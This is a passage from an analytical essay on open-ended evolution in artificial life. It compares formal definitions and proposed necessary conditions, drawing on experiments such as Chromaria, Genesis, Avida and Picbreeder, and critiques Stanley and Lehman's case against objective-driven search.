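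A drawback of pluralism is that people who build artificial worlds can pick whichever kind of open-endedness their own world displays. But a single strict definition could be worse. If it required major transitions to continue forever, it might exclude even biology. Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley both considered these transitions the most important part of open-endedness. Beslon conjectured that biology can't keep producing them, but thought that programmers could get round the limit in a computer, for example through how they assign fitness. Ackley claimed more broadly that no finite system can keep producing them.

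Banzhaf and colleagues calculate how many entities can exist at each level. If *m* entities combine to form one entity at the next level, and no entity belongs to two wholes at once, then an entity at level *k* contains *m<sup>k</sup>* basic parts. If a computer has 10<sup>12</sup> memory cells and *m* is 100, it has room for 10,000 entities at level 4, 100 at level 5 and only one at level 6. Selection would become less effective before the parts ran out, because in a population of 100, luck often outweighs a small advantage. Beneficial mutations are then less likely to spread, and change at the top level becomes largely drift.

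The assumption that wholes don't share parts is too strict for human societies, where one person can belong to a company, a church and a town. The argument also limits only how deeply entities can be nested, which leaves room for an enormous number of new species or inventions at existing levels. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which may be impossible in a finite universe, from effective open-endedness. A system is effectively open-ended at a given time if its highest level still has a large enough population for further innovation or emergence. They judge that the biosphere meets this condition for innovation, but they don't know whether it does for emergence.

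That uncertainty is a strong argument for pluralism. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists who introduced the idea of major transitions, held that the known ones could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. If open-ended evolution required endless major transitions, life on Earth, which motivated the concept, might not qualify.

### Repetition and recurrence

A finite system with fixed, deterministic rules must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. If it has six possible states, it must do so within six steps. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) used this limit, called the Poincaré recurrence time, to define open-ended evolution without mentioning life, adaptation or interest.

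They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can alter the organism's rule. The organism is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- Unbounded evolution: its sequence of states, or of rules, goes on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size.
- Innovation: no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states.

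In their six-state example, the environment switches the organism between two rules. The sequence 3, 5, 6, 4, 1, 5, 6, 4, 1 counts as innovation because neither rule could produce it alone, but it isn't unbounded because it repeats every four steps. A sequence that begins 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2, 5 meets both conditions. State 6 leads first to itself and then to state 4, which can't happen under one fixed rule, and any repetition begins later than it could in an isolated system of six states.

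Adams and colleagues then tested three ways of changing the rule that updates a row of on-or-off cells. A cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules, and an isolated row of *w* cells must repeat within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps. In the first version, the new rule depended on the organism's state, its current rule and the environment. In the second it depended only on the environment, and in the third it changed at random. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. For the first version, these were runs in which the environment was as wide as the organism.

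| Width of organism | Own state and environment | Environment alone | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 0.02 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 cells | 3.41 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 cells | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

At eight cells, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs when the rule depended on the environment alone or changed at random. When the rule depended partly on the organism's own state, open-ended runs were more common in larger environments. They made up 5.34 per cent of runs when the environment was two and a half times as wide as a seven-cell organism. Adams and colleagues concluded that, of the three mechanisms, only dependence on the organism's own state works at larger sizes. They noted that many theorists consider such self-reference a hallmark of life.

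Rows of three to seven cells are weak evidence for this conclusion, especially as the percentages for the favoured mechanism rise and fall as width increases. The innovation condition also excluded almost no runs, since more than 99 per cent met it when the environment or chance controlled the rule. The definition requires only that repetition come late, so an organism can meet it and then repeat itself for ever.

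The definition still requires researchers to choose where the organism ends and its environment begins. When the environment also follows a fixed rule, the two together form a larger finite system, which must repeat within its own recurrence time. The organism counts as open-ended only because of where researchers drew that boundary.

### Undecidability

The recurrence limit doesn't apply to a system with infinitely many possible states. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, studied such systems when they follow a computable rule. Under their weak definition, a system is open-ended if, for every time, there is some other time when its state is more complex. A program that lists every string of bits in order meets this definition on many measures of complexity, so they added a strong definition,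 which also requires that complexity never drop by much.

Their analysis starts from a limit on how much information a computation can create. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. For a system with rule *S*, starting state *M*<sub>0</sub> and state *M<sub>t</sub>* at time *t*,

*K*(*M<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ *K*(*S*) + *K*(*M*<sub>0</sub>) + *K*(*t*) + a constant.

The inequality holds because anyone who knows the rule, the starting state and the time can compute the current state. Writing the number one million in binary takes 20 bits, so after a million steps the state can contain only slightly more than 20 bits beyond those in the rule and the starting state. But *K* is also high for random strings, which we don't think of as rich in structure. For their main results, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used measures that give random strings a low score, such as sophistication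 and a version of logical depth.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. Alan Turing's example was whether a given program will ever halt. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved that, on their measures, complexity can't grow stably without limit in a decidable system, so strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability. They also proved that a system first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin meets this requirement.

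The theorem gives a precise sense in which nobody could predict where such a system will go. It is less helpful in explaining why artificial worlds stall. Undecidability is necessary for strong open-endedness but not sufficient, and Conway's Game of Life is already undecidable on an infinite grid. A real computer has finitely many states, so with enough time and memory someone could answer any question about its future by running it until it repeats a state.

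López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, looked for signs of the same connection in finite systems. A Boolean network is a set of nodes, each on or off, whose next states each depend on a few other nodes. Biologists use such networks as simple models of how genes switch one another on and off. At each of several levels of connectivity, they ran 1,000 random networks of 100 nodes for a million steps. Their measure, Ω, rises when a network keeps moving between repeating cycles, and long cycles and long stays count for more. It is zero if the network settles into one cycle or never repeats.

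Ordinary networks and networks whose rules mutated at random scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules scored best when each node had few connections, while networks with "modal" rules, which let a node respond in some contexts but not in others, scored best when nodes had many. Switching lost almost all of its advantage when the connections were uneven and random sets of nodes updated at each step, but modal rules still did well in densely connected networks.

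López-Díaz and colleagues call these mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent" and regard them as enabling conditions for sustained novelty. The connection to undecidability is loose, because a network of 100 nodes has only 2<sup>100</sup> states and the experiment compared several unusual kinds of update rule, not undecidable systems with decidable ones. The researchers offer Ω as a possible sign of one aspect of open-ended evolution. They say that in its present form it can't by itself detect evolution that creates new variables, because they fixed the nodes in advance.

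### Novel and learnable

Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the observer part of the definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of artefacts, which could be organisms, designs or versions of a program. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time *t* uses them to predict the artefact at a later time *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

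- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later time *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

If the observer stops learning at any point, some later artefact will always be harder to predict than the ones before it. But the longer the observer watches, the better they can predict any given artefact. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, so the system is open-ended only for someone in between, such as an engineering student.

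Random noise isn't open-ended. If a television shows only static, the observer soon learns how the static is distributed. After that, no future frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static stops being novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of static, there is always novelty, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

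AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as open-ended for a human observer. The artefacts are the successive versions of the program during training. Its moves surprised professionals. People have learned to do better against it by studying its play, but further training produces versions that beat even people who have learned from earlier ones. POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them, also counts as open-ended. Random changes to the courses supply the novelty, and because each change is small, an observer can predict fairly well what a course looks like from its ancestors.

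These arguments rest on what people would find surprising rather than on measured losses. Neither system could count as open-ended for ever, because Go has a finite number of positions and POET will run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain that its encoding can describe. Hughes and colleagues deal with this by giving the observer a time horizon. They estimate about one month for AdA, an agent that trains on a space of 25 billion task variants, because its novelty starts to level off after that much training. The novelty condition can't hold exactly under a finite horizon, since nothing follows the last artefact, so it has to describe a trend.

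Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep finding articles that are new and easier to understand because of earlier ones. Eventually the reader starts to forget, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Wikipedia then stops being open-ended for that reader, although its articles haven't changed.

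Whether the growing strings are open-ended depends on how the observer predicts them. Suppose they gain one bit per generation and the loss is the error in predicted length. An observer who always expects the current length to last will be wrong by *T* − *t* bits. This error grows with *T* and shrinks as *t* rises, so both conditions hold and the strings are open-ended for this observer. An observer who notices the trend predicts every length exactly and finds no novelty.

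A cleverer observer doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a point moves one step left or right at random each second. The best prediction of its future position is its present one, and the average squared error of that prediction is *T* − *t*. After 100 steps, this error is 10 for step 110 and 100 for step 200. An observer who waits until step 150 can reduce the error for step 200 to 50. Both inequalities therefore hold even for an observer who knows exactly how the point moves, so the definition doesn't exclude this kind of drift, though it does exclude static. A trait that selection doesn't affect can drift in much the same way, which is the kind of change the neutral shadow controls for.

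Hughes and colleagues could reply that an observer with no interest in the point's position would use a different loss. They say that the choice of loss represents what the observer finds interesting. This is reasonable, but it means that two observers with equal knowledge can disagree about whether a system is open-ended, and the inequalities can't determine which is right.

### Can anyone remove the observer?

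Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros hold that interestingness is subjective, according to an overview Stanley wrote with Packard and colleagues. Packard and colleagues call for a more precise and objective substitute, and describe one candidate from a study of patents by Bedau and colleagues. In that study, a learning algorithm tracked patents as they accumulated, and a new cluster of industries counted as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. This makes interestingness measurable, at least for patents, but someone still has to choose the algorithm and the patent features it uses.

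Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that measurement should be the aim. At York in 2015, Hickinbotham questioned whether the activity statistics strip away too much of a system's complexity to produce a simple measure. But he also proposed an improved measure, applied it to Tierra, and argued that numbers let researchers compare systems and recognise improvements. López-Díaz and colleagues report that by 2023 he and Stepney were arguing that researchers should examine the mechanisms behind open-endedness and not simply try to quantify it. Hughes and colleagues reject this view and consider quantification both possible and important. Stepney and Hickinbotham are right that labelling a system open-ended doesn't explain how it became so, but anyone who proposes a mechanism needs a way to tell whether adding it made a world more open-ended.

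The observer can also be part of the system. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines a process as open-ended for an individual if the individual's knowledge of what is possible, treated as a set of propositions, keeps gaining new ones. This definition suits an economy or a science, where people act on what they think can be done. But any new proposition is enough, so the definition again doesn't specify which additions matter.

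Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, replace the observer's surprise with reward. They object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without learning anything that helps it perform better. The randomly moving point is a simple case of novelty without improvement. Their definition applies to environments, and they develop it for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward without knowing beforehand which actions give the highest rewards.

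The central quantity is the bit-equivalent of a level of reward ρ:

*B*<sub>ρ</sub> = the smallest possible *I*(θ; *A*) for which the expected reward is at least ρ.

Here θ is the unknown part of the environment, *A* is the chosen action, and *I*(θ; *A*) is the information the action carries about θ. The bit-equivalent is the least information an agent needs about its environment to earn a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grows in proportion to time.

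With eight slot machines, three bits are enough to name the best one, so the environment isn't open-ended however large the prizes are. An infinite number of machines with independent payouts isn't enough, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy constructed an open-ended environment called the insatiable bandit. In effect, it has an infinite row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16 per cent of them are worth turning on. The agent can turn on any finite number at once and sees only a noisy total. It can always find more good switches, but it needs more information to do so. The environment remains open-ended even if each reward is only 0 or 1.

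This definition is an improvement because it rules out drift. But a supply of useful information can be endless and still monotonous. Each discovery in the insatiable bandit is one more good switch, much as each adaptation in the growing strings is one more bit. The definition would also be hard to apply to evolution, where there is no explicit reward and the value of a trait changes as other organisms evolve. Whoever specifies the reward also decides what counts as progress, as the observer does by choosing a loss.

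Every definition here depends on somebody's choice of a model, a boundary, a measure of complexity, a loss or a reward. Once that choice is public, other people can apply it to the same data and should get the same answer, so whether a system keeps surprising a particular observer is a question of fact. But the choice of which observer to care about is subjective. Hughes and colleagues give priority to humans because they want artefacts that people will value, while someone who studies bacteria has no reason to do so.

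### Automated judges

Nobody can watch thousands of simulations and judge which are interesting, so some researchers have automated the judgment. ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) uses a vision-language model, a neural network trained to match images with captions. The model turns each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers, so that images it treats as similar have similar lists. To look for open-endedness, ASAL searches for rules whose later frames are unlike any earlier ones, so a world that freezes or returns to an old pattern scores badly.

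Comparing images in this way has advantages over comparing them pixel by pixel, since two frames of random noise look alike even though almost every pixel differs, and a creature that moves across the screen is still the same creature. But ASAL's model doesn't learn during the run, so the score measures novelty but not learnability. The score also depends only on appearance. It may count a change of colour as novel even if the creatures do nothing new, and it could miss a new strategy in a world like Geb.

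Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, object that neural judges are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity, and offer an explicit formula instead. In Flow-Lenia, the version of Lenia in which matter is conserved, they record how many small samples of matter move over a short period, then average the difference in movement over all pairs of samples. If a share *p* of the matter moves in one way and the rest in another, this average is 2*p*(1 − *p*) times the distance between the two kinds of movement. It is zero when everything moves alike and highest when the two groups are equal in size.

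Repeating the calculation over successive windows gives a curve that shows how varied the movement is at each moment. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues smooth the curve over longer and longer periods and measure how much it changes each time the period increases, relative to its size. The result is the multi-scale path divergence. A system scores zero if everything in it moves alike, or if its movements are varied but always to the same degree. A high score means the variety rises and falls over both short and long periods.

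They used the measure to search for rules in Flow-Lenia, in a family of worlds like Conway's Game of Life, and in a world of interacting particles. The rules they found scored higher than random ones from the same world, but this is a weak result. In the Game of Life family it was guaranteed, because they scored all 262,144 rules and took the best. Other tests were more informative. States with more varied movement tended to have futures that diverged more when the researchers disturbed them. The selected systems also reacted more strongly than random ones to an early restriction in space. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues take this as a sign of frustration, the physicists' term for competing interactions that keep a system from settling.

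To compare those futures, however, they needed a neural network that encodes images, so they used one, as ASAL does. The evidence for the formula's value therefore depends partly on a model whose workings are opaque, although the formula itself is transparent. They had also planned to show that their measure leads to worlds as rich as those found with neural judges, but could not find a workable way to make the comparison. A more basic limitation of the formula as a guide to open-endedness is that it never compares the forms a system produces now with those it produced before, so a world that moved irregularly between the same few patterns forever could still score well.

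## What conditions might open-ended evolution need?

The hallmarks listed at York can show that an artificial world has stopped innovating, but explaining why requires a mechanism. Taylor and colleagues used "mechanism" broadly, to include preconditions such as a large population. They presumed that each kind of open-endedness needs its own set of mechanisms, and noted that something can be both a hallmark and a mechanism. For example, a major transition is a sign that evolution is producing new kinds of entity, and it also helps explain the adaptations that follow.

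Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, describes a chemical experiment in which evolution stopped despite variation, heredity and selection. RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of a viral enzyme, and the ones that copied fastest took over. From almost any starting point, the experiment ended with a small molecule of about 200 bases that copied very quickly. In 1988 John Maynard Smith asked what features a system would need for evolutionary change to continue indefinitely, and he thought nobody could answer.

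### Waddington's conditions and Taylor's

In 1969, the biologist Conrad Waddington proposed that evolving phenotypes keep supplying new environments, because every organism's phenotype is part of the environment of other organisms. But organisms must also be able to evolve to exploit these environments. Waddington therefore required that some mutations do more than change a setting in an existing genetic programme and "must actually be able to rewrite the programme". Some species must also have a way to reach the new environments, even if only by drifting there.

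The growing strings meet neither condition, because no string affects another's surroundings and each mutation only adds or flips a bit. Taylor suggests that the programme might be rewritten through structures that happen to have several properties. Selection favours a structure for one property, and another later proves useful. If the organism then duplicates the structure, each copy can specialise. According to Stanley, Lehman and Soros's essay for O'Reilly, Taylor tried to test Waddington's ideas in 2004 in Cosmos, an artificial world of self-copying programs, and found the conditions hard to implement.

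In 2015 Taylor proposed five requirements, and claimed that they are sufficient as well as necessary:

1. Individuals are robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
2. The medium they live in allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
3. Parents can have offspring more complex than themselves.
4. Mutations often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter.
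5. Something keeps driving evolution onwards.

Taylor's fourth and fifth conditions concern the fitness landscape, in which each genotype is a location and its fitness is the height of the ground. The fourth requires paths that don't keep descending into valleys. The fifth requires the landscape to keep changing, chiefly as other organisms evolve.

The requirements can conflict. Tierra and Avida make their programs robust by forbidding them to overwrite one another's memory. This let evolution run much longer than in Core War, an earlier system with no such rule, but it also gave the programs fewer ways to affect one another, which weakens the pressure to keep evolving. The conflict can be avoided. In the soups of random programs, replicators have no protection and spread by overwriting their neighbours, yet Cicala and colleagues found that the compact replicators that took over survived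 mutation better than the first ones.

Taylor's claim that these conditions are sufficient is hard to test because they come close to describing the result. If viable steps are usually available and something always drives the population to take them, evolution will obviously continue. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) agrees that variation, heredity and selection are not enough, but focuses on what major transitions require.

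### Soros and Stanley's four conditions

In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) wanted a short list of conditions that experimenters could test and that worlds quite unlike Earth might satisfy.

1. Individuals must meet a non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. This pass-or-fail test stops the population from degenerating into trivial forms.
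2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees. No designer could write an endless series of such opportunities, so evolution has to supply them.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Otherwise the designer would have to pick opportunities for them, including ones that don't exist yet.
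4. The size and complexity of phenotypes must be unbounded in principle.

The first condition implies that evolution has to start with at least one individual that already meets the criterion. On Earth this was a cell that could reproduce.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left out ranking by fitness. Nobody knows in advance which forms will lead to further discoveries, so a ranking may discard the ancestors of something interesting. A minimal criterion does not compare individuals with each other. They argue that in nature the criterion is to build a copy of oneself, and that fitness is a by-product of this criterion.

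The first condition can't explain why the best-known artificial worlds stalled, because they satisfy it. Tierra's programs must copy themselves, and Polyworld's agents must survive long enough to mate. It is more likely that these worlds stalled because they failed the second condition, since creatures in both soon ran out of new ways to survive and reproduce.

### How Chromaria works

Soros and Stanley tested their conditions in Chromaria, a flat world of pixels with a colourful border around a white background. Creatures called Chromarians must find a place that matches their colours and plant themselves there. One evolved network draws a Chromarian's body. Another sets the connections in the neural network that controls it, which can have up to 30,448 connections. The creature sees a 10-by-10 patch of ground under and in front of it, has a compass, and gets one attempt to plant.

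To judge the attempt, the program sorts the pixels of the body and of the patch into eight colours and adds up the differences:

*d* = Σ |*b<sub>i</sub>* − *g<sub>i</sub>*|,

where *b<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the body that has colour *i* and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the ground. The attempt succeeds if *d* is less than 1. Suppose a Chromarian is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60 per cent blue, 20 per cent magenta and 20 per cent white. Then *d* is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.6, and the creature can plant.

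The test is looser than the difference of at most 12.5 per cent that Soros and Stanley describe. They treat *d* as a score out of eight, but each set of shares adds up to 1, so *d* can never exceed 2. A *d* below 1 therefore means only that more than half of the colouring overlaps. The criterion is non-trivial mainly because a creature has to travel. The program disqualifies any that try to plant too close to where they started.

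A successful Chromarian joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns to reproduce. Once the queue is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest member. Chromaria has no predators or contests. Planted creatures' bodies stay in the world permanently, and later creatures can plant on them if the colours match. A Chromarian with new colours therefore makes new places for others to plant, which is how Chromaria satisfies the second condition. To get the first Chromarian, Soros and Stanley bred a body by hand and then searched for a neural network that could plant it.

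### What happened without the conditions

In 2014 Soros and Stanley removed the second condition by making Chromarians unable to sense one another, so that they could plant only on the original border and background. The researchers ran five of these worlds and five standard ones from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions per world. Creatures spread outwards and developed new colours in every standard world, but in none of the others. Their paths also varied more in the standard worlds, with an average variance in position of 1,273 against 380 in one pair of worlds and 1,579 against 625 in the other.

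This is a clear difference, but the measure exaggerates its importance. Creatures that can use only the border and background will naturally travel to fewer places. The variance also measures how widely creatures roamed during a run, not whether they were still inventing anything at the end.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested the first condition in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016). They ran Chromaria 50 times for 350,000 reproductions, with three versions of the criterion and a fourth setup in which every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. Every 250 reproductions, they sorted the parents into 216 colour types and counted the separate clusters these types formed. The overlaps in the table follow from the formula for *d*.

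| Minimal criterion | Colour overlap needed | Runs | Colour types filled per run | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | More than 80% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| Moderate | More than 50% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| Forgiving | Any | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| None | None | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

With the strict criterion, the world hardly changed, because most creatures with new colours failed to meet it. The worlds without a criterion had the most diverse colours, but their creatures gradually lost the ability to plant, and many crashed into walls. Eventually none tried to plant, so no new bodies appeared and the visible world stopped changing. In all the other worlds, including the strict ones, the rate of successful planting roughly doubled.

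Soros and colleagues take this as confirmation that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion, but the experiment supports only the weaker claim that a population needs some kind of selection to keep a complex behaviour. Any ability will decay if mutations can damage it and selection doesn't remove the damage. None of the 50 runs replaced the criterion with competition or a fitness function, so they can't show that selection must be a pass-or-fail test. Soros and colleagues also allow that a longer run might compensate for a criterion that is too strict, so the strict worlds may only have needed more time.

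Soros's *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) presents the Chromaria project as the first systematic test of such a framework in an artificial world. The project shows that proposed conditions can be tested by experiment, which is an advance on earlier lists. But a necessary condition has to hold in every open-ended system, and results from one world can't establish that. The results also give a reason to doubt that the four conditions are sufficient, since Chromaria meets all of them and its designers claimed to have seen only hints of open-endedness.

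### Choice and unlimited size

Neither the 2014 nor the 2016 experiments removed the third or fourth condition. By 2017 Stanley had relaxed the third, allowing that individuals might not need to choose their interactions if each could interact with all the others, provided a computer could handle it. This makes sense, because the point of choosing was to avoid missing opportunities, and individuals that interact with all the others don't miss any. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the population, from 4,950 for 100 individuals to about 5 billion for 100,000.

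The original condition, that individuals must choose, is still a conjecture, and it looks too strong even for nature. A seed carried by the wind doesn't choose where it lands, and Waddington had required only that some species reach new environments somehow.

Some recent evidence supports the fourth condition. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, describes Genesis, a world in which agents live on a grid of reacting chemicals and no fitness function ranks them. In the latest version, the environments evolve along with the agents. Over 5,000 generations, the networks that encode the agents grew from about 52 nodes to 467. When Sharma limited the networks to 52 nodes, evolution stagnated by generation 1,200, and the number of species fell to 3, compared with 12 in the unlimited run.

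The limit was about the same as the networks' starting size, so the limited population had almost no room to grow. The comparison shows that agents in Genesis need some room, but not that they need unlimited room. The experiments also used only one random seed. Sharma could remove up to 80 per cent of the large network's connections before performance collapsed, and infers that the network's functions are widely distributed. But the result is just as consistent with much of the growth being unnecessary.

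### Does it take an ecology or a better landscape?

Nathaniel Virgo, a researcher at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Japan, challenged the emphasis on interactions between organisms. At York he argued that open-endedness is a property of fitness landscapes, not of the evolutionary process. He used "open-endedness" to mean rising complexity, and thought it might need neither coevolution nor niche construction. It would need a landscape with many dimensions and many qualitatively different solutions, where fitter solutions tend to be more complex and small steps lead from one solution to the next. Evolution may work well only in small regions of such landscapes, but Virgo suggested that populations could evolve towards those regions. He tentatively concluded that researchers might simply need larger search spaces and populations, less trivial fitness functions, weaker selection and more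 computer time.

Lenski's experiments give this view some support. His bacteria kept adapting on an unchanging supply of food, although they also altered the medium themselves. In Avida, a fixed list of rewards was enough for programs to evolve the equals function, but they then ran out of functions to evolve. Virgo would need a landscape that doesn't run out of new adaptations, and nobody knows how to write one by hand.

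Taylor and Dolson take the opposite view. Dolson (2019), in *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems*, argues that ecological interactions create feedback loops that promote diversification, but acknowledges that no strong theory predicts how a given community will evolve. Dolson's own results with 20-bit strings suggest that ecological interactions aren't enough on their own. Penalising resemblance seems mostly to have sent the population back to old genotypes, since such a small landscape has few new ones to reach, however strong the pressure to diversify.

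The soup of Z80 programs gives mixed evidence. Cicala and colleagues found that populations evolving alone on one hard polynomial consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations reliably solved hard polynomials only when they were divided among niches with different tasks and programs occasionally met partners from elsewhere. In the standard set-up, 5 per cent of pairings drew the partner from the whole population. Programs that could solve an easier task thus became starting points for a harder one. This counts against relying on a single rugged landscape, but it doesn't show that organisms must create niches for one another. The researchers wrote all 32 tasks in advance, and Virgo could fairly describe them as one richer landscape. A varied set of fixed tasks can apparently produce some of the effects usually credited to coevolution, at least until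 the programs have solved them all.

Sharma tested niche construction directly in an earlier version of Genesis, where agents could release a chemical that lingered around them. The chemical worked normally in ten runs. In ten others, agents spent energy releasing it but it never appeared, so any difference between the two groups would be due to the chemical and not to the energy spent. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown in either group, and the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both.

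*Genesis* (2026), a companion paper, concludes that modifying the environment is insufficient without frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. The experiment never added such selection, so it couldn't show that this was the missing ingredient. It is also a weak test of niche construction in general. Sharma says the agents can sense two background chemicals and their own energy, but doesn't mention the chemical they release. If they couldn't detect that chemical, it was unlikely to affect their behavior. Genesis also rejects offspring whose genomes are too great a burden to maintain, and this burden grows faster than the genome's length. That rule may have kept the agents simple whatever they did to their surroundings. Comparing real and sham niche construction is an excellent idea, and would be more informative in a world where the agents' changes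 affect survival.

Taylor's later work suggests that the two sides may be explaining different things. In 2018 Taylor concluded that selection, ecology and changing environments bear directly only on exploratory open-endedness, which stays within a known space. Expansive and transformational novelty depend more on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world, such as whether one structure can have several different kinds of effect. On this view, ecology keeps a population changing, and the landscape determines how far it can change. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, since the bit strings were under pressure to change but had no room for novelty, and Avida had a good but finite landscape.

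### Levels, size and time

Steen Rasmussen also emphasises what organisms are made of. He conjectures that open-ended evolution needs parts rich enough to form wholes with new functions, and that those wholes must then form larger ones. Tom Froese, another speaker at York, pointed out that if a whole can vary only in ways that its parts allow, each new level has less freedom than the one below, so the bottom level must be very rich. The new levels in Rasmussen's simulations arose through self-assembly, without reproduction or selection, so the idea that new levels keep evolution going is still a conjecture.

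The simplest explanation is still that artificial worlds need more time and space. Simon McGregor proposed this as the default assumption until someone shows otherwise. It is a useful discipline but almost impossible to refute, because any run that stalled might have been too short or too small. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that size alone is enough. Complexity grew slowly in larger versions of Geb, and a single giant patch took over Hash Chemistry.

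An experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would let the creatures in one population shape one another's environments over a long run and record every environment that arose. A second population would live through the recorded sequence without being able to change it, and a third would stay in one fixed environment. If a rich landscape is enough, all three should keep innovating. If the environment merely has to change, only the third should stall. If creatures must create opportunities for one another as they evolve, the second should stall too. Repeating the experiment in larger worlds would test the effect of size, and preventing creatures from merging into larger individuals would test the effect of new levels. The difficulty is getting the first population to keep innovating, because if it stalls anyway, removing a condition can show only whether innovation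 stalls sooner.

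## Why does Stanley argue against searching by objective?

Stanley and Joel Lehman had argued against fitness rankings for years before Soros and Stanley left such rankings out of their four conditions. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) linked the failure of machine learning on very ambitious problems to the failure of artificial worlds to keep producing novelty. They suggested that in both cases selection can block changes that would lead to a solution or to further novelty.

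A woven finger trap shows how. It tightens when you pull your fingers apart, and to get out you must first push them together, which seems to trap them further. A program that rewarded distance between the fingers would go on pulling. Researchers call an objective deceptive when following it leads a search away from the goal. The fullest statement of the argument is by Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, and it runs roughly as follows:

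1. The stepping stones to an ambitious discovery usually don't resemble it, so nobody can recognise them in advance.
2. A search by objective keeps the candidates that score closest to the goal and discards the rest.
3. Such a search will therefore usually discard the stepping stones to an ambitious goal, and fail.
4. A search that keeps candidates because they are new or interesting will hold on to some of those stepping stones.
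5. Ambitious discoveries are therefore more likely to come from a search that isn't aiming at them.

Stanley's argument depends mostly on the claim that stepping stones don't resemble what they lead to. This is false for the 20-bit strings, where each step towards the best string raises the score. It fits Avida better, where no population evolved the equals function unless simpler functions also earned rewards. But Avida also shows that an objective can work if somebody rewards the right intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley reply that whoever chooses those rewards must already know the route, which becomes less likely as goals become more ambitious.

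This argument risks being circular. If "ambitious" just means that nobody knows the route, the first premise is true only by definition. The argument needs cases where people can name the goal independently and then trace how somebody reached it.

### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder, a website built in Stanley's laboratory, provides such cases. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more, and got a new set of mutated offspring. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it. Users started with simple abstract patterns and bred recognisable butterflies, cars, apples and a skull.

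A small neural network draws each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting the pixel's brightness or colour. Different neurons apply different mathematical functions. A bell curve, for example, is the same on both sides of its peak, so a neuron that uses one can make the whole picture symmetrical. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with tiny networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections.

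The skull image on Picbreeder took 74 generations to evolve. According to Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users selected those images because they liked them, not as steps toward a skull. Visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating.

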